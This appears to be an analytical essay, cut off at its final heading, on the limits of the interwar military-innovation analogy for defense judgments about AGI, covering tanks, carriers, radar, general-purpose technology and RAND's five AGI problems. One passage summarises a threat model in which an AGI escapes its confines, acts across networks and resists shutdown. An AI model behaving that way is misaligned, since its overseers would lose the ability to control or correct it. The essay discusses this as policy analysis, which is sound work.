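# Limits of the interwar innovation analogy for defense judgments about AGI

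## The argument from the interwar years to AGI

The interwar analogy is the argument that lessons from military innovation between 1919 and 1939 apply to how defense institutions should treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In those years the major powers had access to much the same new machines, including tanks, aircraft carriers and radar, but used them very differently. Some defense writers use that record to explain why a military might fail to see the value of a new technology, and others use it to advise militaries on what to do.

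Tanks and carriers are platforms, meaning distinct pieces of equipment that a service can buy, hold, test and assign to units. Radar is less clearly a platform, because a radar station was useful only to people who could act on what it detected.

### Tanks, carriers and radar between the wars

Britain came out of the First World War ahead in tanks. It had the machines, a separate tank corps and writers such as J. F. C. Fuller with bold ideas for using them, but it entered the next war without an armored force to match Germany's. Andrew Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, attributes this partly to an army that could not reorganize itself and partly to strategy, because British leaders hoped never again to send an army to fight on the Continent. German officers could not plan on avoiding a continental war. The Treaty of Versailles had cut their army to 100,000 men and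 stripped it of tanks and aircraft, so they looked to mobility to make up for numbers. Williamson Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, describes how their commander, Hans von Seeckt, set up fifty-seven committees to study the lessons of the war, and how troops trained with plywood-covered cars in place of tanks. The French army also studied the war, but it focused on battles that supported its existing doctrine, and in the 1930s General Maurice Gamelin forbade officers to publish without the High Command's approval. Germany built its 1940 offensive against France around ten panzer divisions, as The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* recounts. These divisions made up less than a tenth of German forces, and ordinary infantry and artillery got them across the Meuse.

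The pioneer fell behind with carriers, too. The Royal Navy put aircraft to sea on HMS Furious in 1917, but Peter Singer notes in *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years* that it never moved far past its early designs. The Royal Air Force owned the aircraft on the navy's ships. British admirals also needed carriers less than the Americans did, since Britain lay within flying range of its likely enemies, while the US Navy had to plan for a war across the Pacific. Before the US Navy had an operational carrier, officers at the Naval War College in Newport played out carrier battles in war games and concluded that a carrier's worth lay in the number of aircraft it could launch at once. William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, used his friends in Congress to keep his post and to open careers for fliers. By the early 1930s, according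 to Murray, the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga carried over five times as many aircraft as British carriers. Japan also built a strong carrier force.

In radar, by contrast, Britain finished ahead. Hugh Dowding, who headed the Royal Air Force's research and development from 1931, funded the first radar experiments in 1935. He then took over Fighter Command, where he joined the radar stations and the fighters in one air defense system. He could build on the system Britain already had by 1918, which lacked only radar. Neville Chamberlain's government helped by putting its money into fighters, largely against the air force's advice. Murray argues that German commanders bombed the radar stations only in the first days of the Battle of Britain because they never understood that the stations fed a larger system. Germany had no true air defense system until British raids on Hamburg in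 July 1943 forced it to build one.

### How the cases became a source of lessons

The causes in these stories include a treaty, geography, a prime minister and a few stubborn officers. The scholars who turned the stories into a standard set of lessons disagreed about which causes mattered most, so anyone who borrows the lessons is relying on disputed explanations.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany to test two theories: organization theory, in which armed forces follow their own habits and interests, and balance-of-power theory, in which states fit their doctrine to the threats around them. He found the balance of power the more useful explanation of the German blitzkrieg, British air defense and the French defensive doctrine. This finding counts against blaming interwar failures on organizations.

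Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) instead looked for the sources of innovation inside the services. He argues that peacetime innovation happens when respected senior officers develop a new theory of how to win, turn it into concrete tasks and create promotion paths for the officers who practice them. A reviewer quoted by the publisher summarized some of the book's negative findings, which were that civilian leaders had little influence on innovation and that better intelligence about likely enemies had little to do with it. Moffett's career fits Rosen's account well, apart from his friends in Congress, while Chamberlain's backing of fighters fits Posen's.

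Andrew Marshall turned the interwar years into a planning tool, which neither book did. He directed the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American forces with those of rivals for the US Department of Defense. Since the 1970s his staff had been reading Soviet officers who believed that a period of major change in warfare had begun, and in 1991 he assigned Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to find out whether they were right. Krepinevich's study, finished in July 1992, defined a "military-technical revolution" as new technology, built into military systems, that combines with new operational concepts and new organization to fundamentally change how forces fight. By this definition technology alone was not enough, as Britain's experience with tanks had shown. Analysts soon renamed the concept the revolution in military affairs.

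In a foreword for the study's publication in 2002, Marshall gave two reasons for turning to the 1920s and 1930s. The period had seen change on the scale he expected. He also thought US military institutions were still reasonably close to what they had been then, so studies of the best American performance might teach others how to innovate. This second reason requires the institutions of the two periods to be similar but not the technologies, and Marshall did not know which technologies would matter.

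Marshall was also fairly tentative. *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (Lawrence, 2025) recirculated an August 1993 memo in which he asked for a more active search for insight into doctrine, operational concepts and organization. Lawrence, a military historian, does not endorse the memo and believes in an evolution in military affairs. In a May 1994 memo that appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall called the coming revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture" and proposed ten to twenty years of experiment. The interwar lesson he found most compelling was that the countries that did well in the first years of the war had developed their concepts, changed their organizations and trained beforehand.

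Marshall also commissioned the research behind the standard collection of cases, Murray and Allan Millett's *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996). In later lectures, Murray drew on that work to identify four influences on whether a military innovates: its strategic context, its institutional framework, its leaders and, most important in his view, its culture. But he also doubted in those lectures that 1920 to 1939 was the best model for the century ahead. Early forms of nearly every new kind of warfare had already appeared in the First World War, most of the successful innovators had a definite enemy in mind, and civilian technology was changing at a fairly steady pace. He thought the years from 1872 to 1914 might be closer to the present, because electricity, the telephone and the internal combustion engine were then remaking civilian life, and armies learned what these changes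 meant for them only after the war started.

That is a large concession from a co-editor of the standard work, but people still borrow lessons from the interwar period. The U.S. Air Force points its people to Rosen's book for "organizational lessons from the past", and Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* turns the carrier story into a general rule that invention creates possibilities, but whether a navy realizes them depends on institutional learning.

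### From carriers to AI

Singer had drones, cyberwarfare and lasers in mind when he wrote his essay. His example of a doubter is John Herr, the US Army's last chief of cavalry. Herr listened only to officers who agreed with him, and his staff sent him only the news articles that seemed to prove him right. In 1939 he warned Congress against assuming that "the untried machine can displace the proved and tried horse". Much of the interwar analogy's appeal comes from figures like Herr, because no official wants to be the one who said the same about AI.

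The most careful application of the analogy to AI is Owen Daniels's 2023 paper *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, which draws advice for the Department of Defense from the development of the American carrier. The navy was planning for a specific opponent in a specific ocean, so its officers could test ideas against realistic problems, and Daniels wants AI experiments built around China in the same way. He warns that war games that simply assume AI will perform consistently provide no reliable evidence about how to use it. He also concludes from Moffett's example that someone has to navigate the bureaucracy. Moffett brought aviators into the regular officer corps, where they could rise to command carriers and fleets, and he won over senior officers with experimental results. Daniels acknowledges that luck played a part, since the navy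 was not guaranteed a leader like Moffett, and the loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor arguably forced it to rely on carriers.

His article uses Japan as the contrast, describing a navy whose hierarchy missed the carrier's value and failed to develop officers with aviation experience. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Krepinevich judged that both navies had seen the carrier's potential and acted on it, so neither gained the kind of dominance at sea that Germany had on land from 1939 to 1942.

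One of Daniels's two aims is to show where the comparison breaks down. A carrier belonged to one service and one kind of warfare, whereas AI has uses in every service and kind of warfare, from navigation to intelligence analysis. He therefore expects any revolution to combine AI with a particular field, as in "AI-cyber" or "AI-autonomy", and he does not expect an application that works in one setting to work in another. When he wrote, the Pentagon's lead office for AI sat at the policy level, but the services would have to build and test most of the applications. Companies and universities led the field, and the military trailed them and bought through procurement rules that could not keep pace.

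In a companion essay for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels applied each part of Marshall's framework (technology, systems, operations and organization) to AI. He found fast but uneven technical progress and almost no change in how American or Chinese forces were organized, and concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term. He also warned that analysts who dismiss even seemingly irrelevant applications offhand risk giving a more creative adversary an advantage. One of the analogy's best users thus reached a skeptical conclusion about the near term without sharing the interwar cavalrymen's resistance to new technology. Some of the technical evidence behind his judgment is now outdated.

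As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved open problems in mathematics, though they still make mistakes on some questions that most people find easy.

Whether all this amounts to AGI, or nearly does, depends on the definition, which remains unsettled. Some definitions require a system to match humans, and others require it to surpass them. Some count only economically valuable work, and some require that a system run for long periods without supervision. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, uses a demanding definition. He expects, within a decade or less, an AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, scale and scope, and he argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage it. If he is right, the interwar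 toolkit of bureaus, exercises and promotion paths will not help much.

The vagueness affects doubters as well. Unlike Herr, who could inspect a tank, they have no existing AGI to examine. An officer who says "I don't believe in AGI" may mean that it will not arrive soon, that the term is muddled, or that it will matter less in war than its makers think.

### The premises, and two uses of them

Few writers set the argument out in full. Its parts are roughly these:

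1. Some interwar militaries undervalued tanks, carriers or radar, and they did so for organizational reasons, such as careers, loyalties, or a doctrine that nobody could challenge.
2. AGI is similar to those arms, and today's militaries are similar to those militaries, in the respects that produced the outcome.
3. *Diagnostic use:* doubt about AGI inside a defense institution today is therefore probably an organizational failing.
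4. *Prescriptive use:* the measures that helped then (giving one organization the mission, experimenting, joining scientists to users) will therefore help now.

The claim about the interwar militaries is true of some of them. Gamelin's order on publications and Herr's filtered newspapers were clearly organizational failings. But Britain's reluctance to build an army for the Continent was a national strategic choice, and the US Army's weakness owed much to Congress's reluctance to spend money and to garrisons scattered over thousands of miles. Murray also warns that historians who work backward from the breakthrough on the Meuse or the Battle of Midway can easily pick out the decisions that led there, but tend to leave out how uncertain everything looked at the time.

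Two of his own examples show that doubt about a new technology is a poor guide to which militaries will use it well. Gerd von Rundstedt, later a field marshal, watched one of the German tank trials and told the armor pioneer Heinz Guderian that it was all nonsense, yet the German army went on to make the best use of tanks. The US Army Air Corps, by contrast, had plenty of faith in new technology. Its officers convinced themselves that high-altitude precision bombing would meet no serious air defense and let the theory harden into dogma. They learned otherwise in two raids on the German town of Schweinfurt.

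The diagnostic argument therefore requires knowing how often sound institutions also doubted new weapons and how often they were right to, which cannot be learned from the famous failures. Without that, one can say only that failing institutions contained doubters. Rand (2026) makes the argument anyway in *Don't make Marshal Foch's mistake on AI*, a letter to the Guardian that likens complacency about AI to the failure of imagination that led to the French army's collapse in 1940. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reaches the same verdict without the history. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he argues that present bias and slow adaptation have left the national security establishment unprepared. Evidence about how today's institutions behave could confirm a claim like his, and it would be better evidence than anything from 1940.

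Using the analogy to prescribe policy requires different support. There must be evidence that the interwar measures caused the later successes and that whatever made them work then is still in place. A clear example of this use is *Midway to Milliseconds*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which Jessica Maksimov credits interwar war games with the victory at Midway and asks Congress to fund a joint crisis simulation center in the Pentagon. The center would train specialists in war-gaming, gather past results in one digital database and measure whether games prepare leaders for AI-enabled warfare. Maksimov has good reasons to think current games are poor, including thin records and uninventive scenarios. But the victory at Midway does not show whether a game can teach officers about AI as the Newport games taught them about carriers.

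A person can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Marshall recommended a decade or more of experiment for a revolution he regarded as a conjecture, and he did not criticize those who doubted it. Conversely, someone could think the Pentagon's doubters are quite wrong about AGI and still see no point in creating an AGI equivalent of the Bureau of Aeronautics, if the technology is held by companies outside military command.

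### How to test an analogy

Both uses depend on the remaining claim, that of similarity. In every argument from analogy, two things are alike in some known ways, one of them has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that nobody has found a general rule for separating good arguments of this kind from bad ones, and that counting likenesses won't do it. For example, "has the same color as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one color tend to gather in groups, yet it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

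Philosophers offer a way to sort the material when comparing an old case with a new one. John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is everything true of the old case that may or may not be true of the new one. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse added conditions for using the sorted list, two of which matter for military history. First, the likenesses must be causally connected, in the old case, to the feature one wants to carry over. Second, the known differences must not include anything essential to that causal connection.

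Requiring a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted one is arguably too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity in the laboratory, because lightning and electricity already shared twelve other properties. He knew of no causal link between those twelve and the thirteenth. A strong enough correlation can support an inference without a known cause. But students of the interwar years have only a handful of countries and a few technologies, far too few to establish a correlation, so their inferences must rest almost entirely on a causal account.

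The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that merely show an idea deserves investigation. The diagnostic use needs the first kind, since it holds that a doubter is *probably* failing. The second kind can often be enough for the prescriptive use. If the history makes it reasonable to think that a cheap experiment might prove useful, that may be reason enough to run one, though an expensive reorganization would need stronger support.

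Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a simpler version of the method to officials and officers at Harvard and set it out in *Thinking in Time*. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they advise decision makers to first separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed, and then list the likenesses and differences between the present case and the past one. They use Harry Truman's decisions in 1950 as a warning. Truman saw the North Korean invasion as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s, and none of his advisers questioned the parallel. Even if the parallel held, the lesson of the 1930s was to repel the invader and restore the border. Truman instead sent the army on into North Korea, and China entered the war.

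Lists of similarities and differences can mislead too. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, wrote a memo for President Johnson that compared America's position in Vietnam with France's and found almost only differences. He had used France's position in 1954, when it was on the verge of defeat. Its position in 1950 or 1951 would have looked much more like America's.

Two similarities between the carrier case and the present illustrate the method. People find it striking that the United States faced a rival across the Pacific then and faces one now. The ocean mattered to carriers because American forces had to fight across thousands of miles with few bases, and aircraft at sea were a way to do it. The width of the Pacific has no comparable connection to whether AGI works or whether a military will misjudge it. Having a named opponent is a better comparison. Murray thinks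 it helped the planners by giving them a definite problem to solve. It would have helped just as much if the opponent had been in Europe, as it did for the German army.

The second item is a difference in who can alter the equipment. After Joseph Reeves took the navy's first carrier, the Langley, to sea in 1925, he and his officers learned to make better use of arresting cables, invented crash barriers and found faster ways to refuel and rearm. Within a year the ship could operate forty-eight aircraft in simulated combat, up from fourteen. The ship, the aircraft and the crew all belonged to the navy, and it is hard to imagine this result without the freedom to experiment with them. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) normally keeps the trained parameters of its best models to itself. A military customer can change the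 instructions, tools and procedures around such a model, but it cannot retrain the model unless the company agrees. By Hesse's conditions, this difference counts against the carrier lesson, because the Langley's improvement depended on the navy's freedom to alter its equipment. It is not yet known how much of that freedom a military could regain through a contract or by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to run and alter.

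## Single-purpose platforms and a general-purpose technology

Besides ownership, the Langley and an AI model differ in their range of uses. The ship had one job, launching and recovering aircraft, while the same model can draft a report and look for flaws in a computer network. Economists call technologies with such a wide range of uses general-purpose technologies, and electricity is the standard example. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such a technology in 1995 as one that keeps improving, spreads across the economy, and yields its full benefits only when people invent other things to go with it.

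### Three features and five technologies

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies this definition to armed forces. Every technology improves somewhat over time, but a general-purpose technology supports a line of research that keeps producing new versions. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it in many different ways. It also has strong complementarities, so most of its benefit arrives only after related technologies change. Factories, for example, needed new machine tools before they could give each machine its own electric motor.

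A technology must have all three features to qualify, and the interwar arms had at most two and a half.

| Technology | Keeps improving | Pervasive | Needs complementary inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Yes | No, a weapon with few other uses | Yes: radios, supply trucks, supporting aircraft |
| Carrier | Yes, largely through its aircraft | No | Yes: aircraft, arresting gear, crash barriers |
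| Radar | Yes | Partly: air defense, gunnery, navigation | Yes: a command system that acts on its reports |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The tank and the carrier were not pervasive enough to be general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe judge aircraft the same way. Aircraft kept improving and combined well with other technologies, but their engines had a limited range of uses. As a rough test, Ding and Dafoe note that people speak of the "computerization" of a military but have no such word for what aircraft engines did.

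Radar is harder to classify. Ding and Dafoe treat it as a late application of electricity that grew out of Heinrich Hertz's 1888 work on electromagnetic waves. They date its arrival to the 1940s, though Britain had it earlier. Radar had more uses than a tank, and it probably depended on its complements more than any other interwar arm did, since Dowding's stations would have achieved little without control rooms and fighters. But it never spread through the economy as electric power did.

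AI is probably a general-purpose technology. Ding told The Wire China that AI patents draw citations from a broader range of other fields than biotechnology or blockchain patents do, and that job postings show a similar pattern across industries. AI also has many military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) says that AI advances robotics, cyber operations, hypersonic flight and the tracking of objects in space. Ding cautions that it is difficult to identify a general-purpose technology before it has had a major effect. Electricity was used largely for lighting at first, and its biggest productivity gains came much later, in factories.

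### Electricity and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe object that scholars built theories of military innovation on relatively narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. These theories explain which militaries adopt an innovation by how well it suits their culture, budget and organization. The interwar lessons come largely from this literature.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology, unlike a single-purpose platform, affects a military through many innovations in many branches, which makes its effects hard to foresee. Some of the largest effects are indirect, because the technology makes civilian industry more productive and a productive economy supplies better weapons. They cite Michael Beckley's analysis of hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987, which found that economic productivity was correlated with military effectiveness. The effects also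 come late, because much else has to change first. The militaries that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

Electricity fits the first three claims well. Observers in the 1890s expected electrical weapons. One forecast rays of destruction that would revolutionize war, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless and electric firing of guns. On dreadnought battleships, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct heavy guns centrally at long range. Electric motors also made mass production possible, and in the Second World War American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

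All this took decades. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about forty years after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Their resistance resembles that in accounts of interwar innovation, so resistance from inside the organization is not limited to platforms.

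Militaries also came to depend on civilian industry. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had chosen direct current for its coastal forts while civilian utilities were moving to alternating current, and it eventually switched too because running separate systems was expensive.

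Ding and Dafoe test the claim about industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was eager to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists, subsidized firms and provided places to test equipment, and it became good at a few applications. Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn about its electric mines, and in 1904 the Russians jammed Japanese naval radio. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

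Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its slow electrification might only show that poor countries adopt everything late. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period and also changed warfare but had few uses. Russia did much better with them. Its navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. If general poverty or a backward military culture had been the main obstacle to electrification, it should have held back submarines as well.

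The comparison makes those explanations less likely, but it covers only two technologies and two countries, so it cannot rule out much else. A navy could concentrate its few experts in a small submarine force, whereas an army needs signalers everywhere, so the gap may partly reflect scale. The measure of success is also loose, since British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic and Russia's Bars class sank eight, which is not obviously parity. Submarines also relied on storage batteries underwater, so a country with a weak electrical industry did fairly well with at least one demanding electrical machine.

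Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Their evidence shows that a weak industry can cancel out a military's efforts, but not how often this happens. Russia's program used methods much like two of the three interwar measures, experimenting and connecting scientists with users, but it still failed to electrify the army.

Industrial capacity explains less when both rivals have strong industries. Britain and the United States could both build ships and aircraft in the 1920s, and differences in strategy and organization explain much of how they used them. The United States and China may be in a similar position with AI. Ding doubts this, partly because he counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

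### AI as an engine

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and calls it broader than a missile, a submarine or a tank. His example is image recognition, which can tag vacation photos or pick out objects in drone footage, as the Pentagon's Project Maven set out to do.

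Horowitz confined the article to narrow AI, systems built for one task, such as playing Go. He left AGI aside because experts disagreed about whether it was near or hundreds of years away. Today's leading models are far less narrow than his examples, which, if anything, strengthens the comparison with an engine.

Horowitz nevertheless uses the carrier to warn that the United States risks repeating the Royal Navy's experience. This is consistent because he distinguishes a technology from a military innovation, meaning a significant change in how a military organizes and fights. AI could enable many such changes, and each will be easy or hard depending on what it costs and whose position it threatens. Project Maven was relatively easy because automated video analysis did not disrupt any high-status specialty. A system for managing battles would probably require new specialties and changes in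 promotion, as Rosen found that earlier innovations did.

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about which militaries stand to gain from AI. Horowitz thought that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries, although high computing costs could have the opposite effect. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo does not electrify an army. Both views could be right if access to AI spreads quickly but skill in using it does not, which is roughly what happened with tanks between the wars.

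### Tanks and radar as applications

Comparing a tank with electricity is not quite fair, because a tank is one application of the internal combustion engine, which also powered trucks, tractors and aircraft. Radar, similarly, is an application of radio, and so of electricity. On this view, the interwar militaries were also learning to use general-purpose technologies, one application at a time, and a tank should be compared with a particular military use of AI.

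Brett Steele's *Military Reengineering Between the World Wars* (2005), a RAND study, supports this objection. Steele treats interwar change as a set of responses to the internal combustion engine and explicitly compares it with how American forces were adopting civilian computing. By his account, few officers disputed the need for tanks and trucks, but they argued over whether the new machines could fit into existing ways of fighting. The Italian, British and American armies acquired the machines and largely kept their methods. The French army and the US Army Air Corps changed their methods based on false assumptions. The Red Army, the Wehrmacht and the US Marine Corps changed theirs in largely correct ways, though all three still ran into serious trouble in combat.

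Krepinevich describes the period in similar terms in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994). Better combustion engines, aircraft design, radio and radar made blitzkrieg and carrier aviation possible. British and French armored forces in 1940 were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, but the Germans had a better concept and organization for using them.

The combustion engine does fairly well on Ding and Dafoe's own verbal test for a general-purpose technology, because Steele writes about the "motorization" and "mechanization" of armies. Ding and Dafoe might still object that engines are too narrow to count, as they say of aircraft propulsion.

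The objection therefore supports the analogy only for particular military uses of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) similarly argues that people should judge particular systems and never "AI" in general. Steele's history helps explain why the analogy does not extend to AI as a whole. Germany used the combustion engine very effectively in 1940 but then lost a long war in which production and logistics mattered most. The Soviet commander Mikhail Tukhachevsky had persuaded Stalin to fit the first Five-Year Plan to the needs of a war of attrition, and American aircraft factories made up for much of what the Air Corps had got wrong about bombing. Organization explains a good deal of the panzer divisions' early success, but industrial capacity explains more of the combustion engine's overall effect on the war, roughly as Ding and Dafoe would predict.

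### Cyber operations and staff work

Cyber operations are a current military use of AI that comes fairly close to a platform. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 required US Cyber Command to write a five-year AI roadmap, and the command set up an AI task force in 2024, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It also has a chief AI officer and a budget line called "AI for Cyber Operations". Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reports that the command requested $5 million for this work in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. Task Force Lexington, a unit in the army's cyber command, has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

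Moffett would have recognized much of this work. It has money, posts and identifiable opponents, and some of its trials have clear results, such as whether an agent gets into a test network.

The equipment is less familiar. Cyber Command is testing commercial AI and building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models as the technology changes, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The army's cyber command has purposely avoided commercial frontier models, so two closely related organizations use different kinds of tools. Opponents can also use the commercial products, whereas interwar Japan could study American carriers but not use them. In Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) cited a Google report that hostile actors were using its Gemini model at every stage of cyber operations.

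Staff work, the planning, reporting and coordination that headquarters do, is much less like a platform. Every unit does some of it, so it has no natural single owner. Its quality is also hard to judge, because an army seldom finds out how a different plan would have turned out. A tank battalion could not do staff work, but there is no clear line between AI for staff work and AI for other purposes. According to DefenseScoop, the army's cyber task force helps with anything from writing situation reports to "agentic red teaming", in which AI agents play the attacker.

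Some staff work might still become more like a platform. Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of The Economist, told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that people should look for transformative uses of AI in decision support. He meant systems like those American headquarters used to help Ukraine, which combine phone records, radio signals and satellite images into one picture for commanders. A military could give such a system an owner and a budget and run exercises with it, which would be hard to do for the routine writing in thousands of offices, where AI will probably spread more the way the telephone did.

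The interwar lessons carry over best to uses of AI that have an owner, a definite problem and results that someone can check. A military that runs many uses on the same model faces a further difficulty, because a change to the model can affect all of them at once, whereas replacing a tank's engine had no effect on the navy's ships.

### Whether AGI is like electricity

Even electricity may be too modest a comparison for AGI, because it cannot pursue a goal or design an experiment. Ding and Dafoe note that autonomy sets some AI systems apart, which is one of their cautions about applying their findings to AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points to AI agents that act on their own and might even replace human actors.

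The ability to do research may matter more for Ding and Dafoe's theory. They expect long delays because people have to make many complementary inventions before a general-purpose technology delivers its benefits. An AI that could make some of those inventions would shorten the wait, and AI systems have already solved open problems in mathematics. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz considers what might follow if AGI were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins. They might find materials that make aircraft harder to detect by radar, batteries that make energy weapons more practical, or better ways to locate submarines. It would be hard to predict when each would come.

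Horowitz, however, doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment, and he distinguishes a technical breakthrough from adoption by a government. Much of what must change for adoption is mundane, such as training, regulations and budget rules. An AI could draft a new regulation in seconds, but an official would still have to approve it. The US Navy's trouble with radio came after the invention was available. AI research could therefore remove delays in invention but leave delays in adoption largely in place, and it is uncertain how much time that would save.

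### RAND's five problems and their interwar counterparts

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five problems that AGI might create for national security: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who gain access to dangerous weapons, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability. Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top one percent of human programmers. Some of the five problems have much closer interwar counterparts than others.

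Systemic shifts have the closest interwar parallel. Mitre thinks widespread use of AGI could change the balance between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between centralized and decentralized command. Interwar technologies caused similar shifts. Radar made aircraft easier to find, carriers moved a fleet's striking power from guns to planes, and the German army combined tanks with initiative at the front. Mitre also says that adopting a technology tends to matter more than inventing it, which is the lesson usually drawn from the British carriers. But AGI might alter several of these balances at once, before a military has worked out its response to any of them.

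A wonder weapon would give its first owner a sudden and decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. The fall of France in six weeks shows that an interwar innovation could be decisive against a major power, but Germany's advantage came from how it used machines that its enemies also had. Japan's carrier attack on Pearl Harbor was sudden, but the American carriers were away from port and fought at Midway six months later. Neither case involved a secret capability that left an opponent unable to respond.

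The earlier record has better examples of wonder weapons that disappointed, including the electric rays of the 1890s and the Air Corps' unescorted bombers. Horowitz is also wary of assuming that a state could switch off an enemy's hardened networks at will. He notes that Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was very hard to carry out. These examples justify asking for evidence about any claimed wonder weapon, but they cannot show that AGI will fail to produce one.

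The instability that AGI might cause has a partial interwar counterpart, since governments then raced to rearm and worried about one another's fleets and bombers. Mitre worries that the race for AGI could itself lead to war, because states may act on what they believe a rival's system can do. According to Horowitz, the argument for a preemptive strike over AGI assumes that AGI is a finish line, that coming second has no value, and that the attacker can see how close its rival is. He doubts all three. Only the last assumption held for aircraft carriers. Others could observe a carrier during its years in the shipyard, and a navy that finished its carrier second still had a carrier. An AI project is harder to observe, and a government might act on the other two assumptions even if they were false.

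Mitre worries that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that guides an untrained person through making a dangerous weapon. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but says advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers. Tanks and carriers posed no comparable problem. A person who learned how a tank worked still needed a factory, fuel and a trained crew, so these weapons kept military power mostly in the hands of states.

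Cybersecurity already offers some evidence of this effect. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack. The case shows commercial AI extending what a low-skilled attacker can attempt. But the reported break-ins relied on stolen credentials and devices with weak passwords, so the case does not show that an amateur could build a biological or nuclear weapon.

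Artificial entities have no counterpart among interwar weapons. Mitre describes an AGI that might escape its confines, act across computer networks and resist attempts to turn it off. Interwar governments did sometimes lose control of armed forces, as Tokyo did when Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931, but the officers made those decisions, not their equipment. Some of Mitre's advice, such as giving AI to operators and letting them experiment, would suit an interwar reformer. But in a video accompanying the testimony, he also says the government should prepare plans for a loss of control, which navies never needed for their carriers.

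NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, a government that speeds up its work on AGI because it fears a rival's wonder weapon gives that rival a reason to hurry too, and both may then spend less time checking whether their systems will stay under control.

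## What a military controls when a private firm builds the technology

The US Navy could experiment freely with the Langley because it owned the ship. Owning a technology involves several powers, however, and a military can have some of them without the rest. Five matter for the comparison with AI:

1. holding a copy, on equipment that the supplier cannot reach or take back
2. deciding what to use it for
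3. altering it
4. understanding how it works, well enough to predict when it will fail
5. directing the next version, by building it or by telling the maker what to build

A military that installs a commercial AI model has roughly the control that a driver has over a leased car. It holds the model and decides how to use it, but generally isn't allowed to alter it and has little influence on the next version.

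### Buying aircraft from private firms

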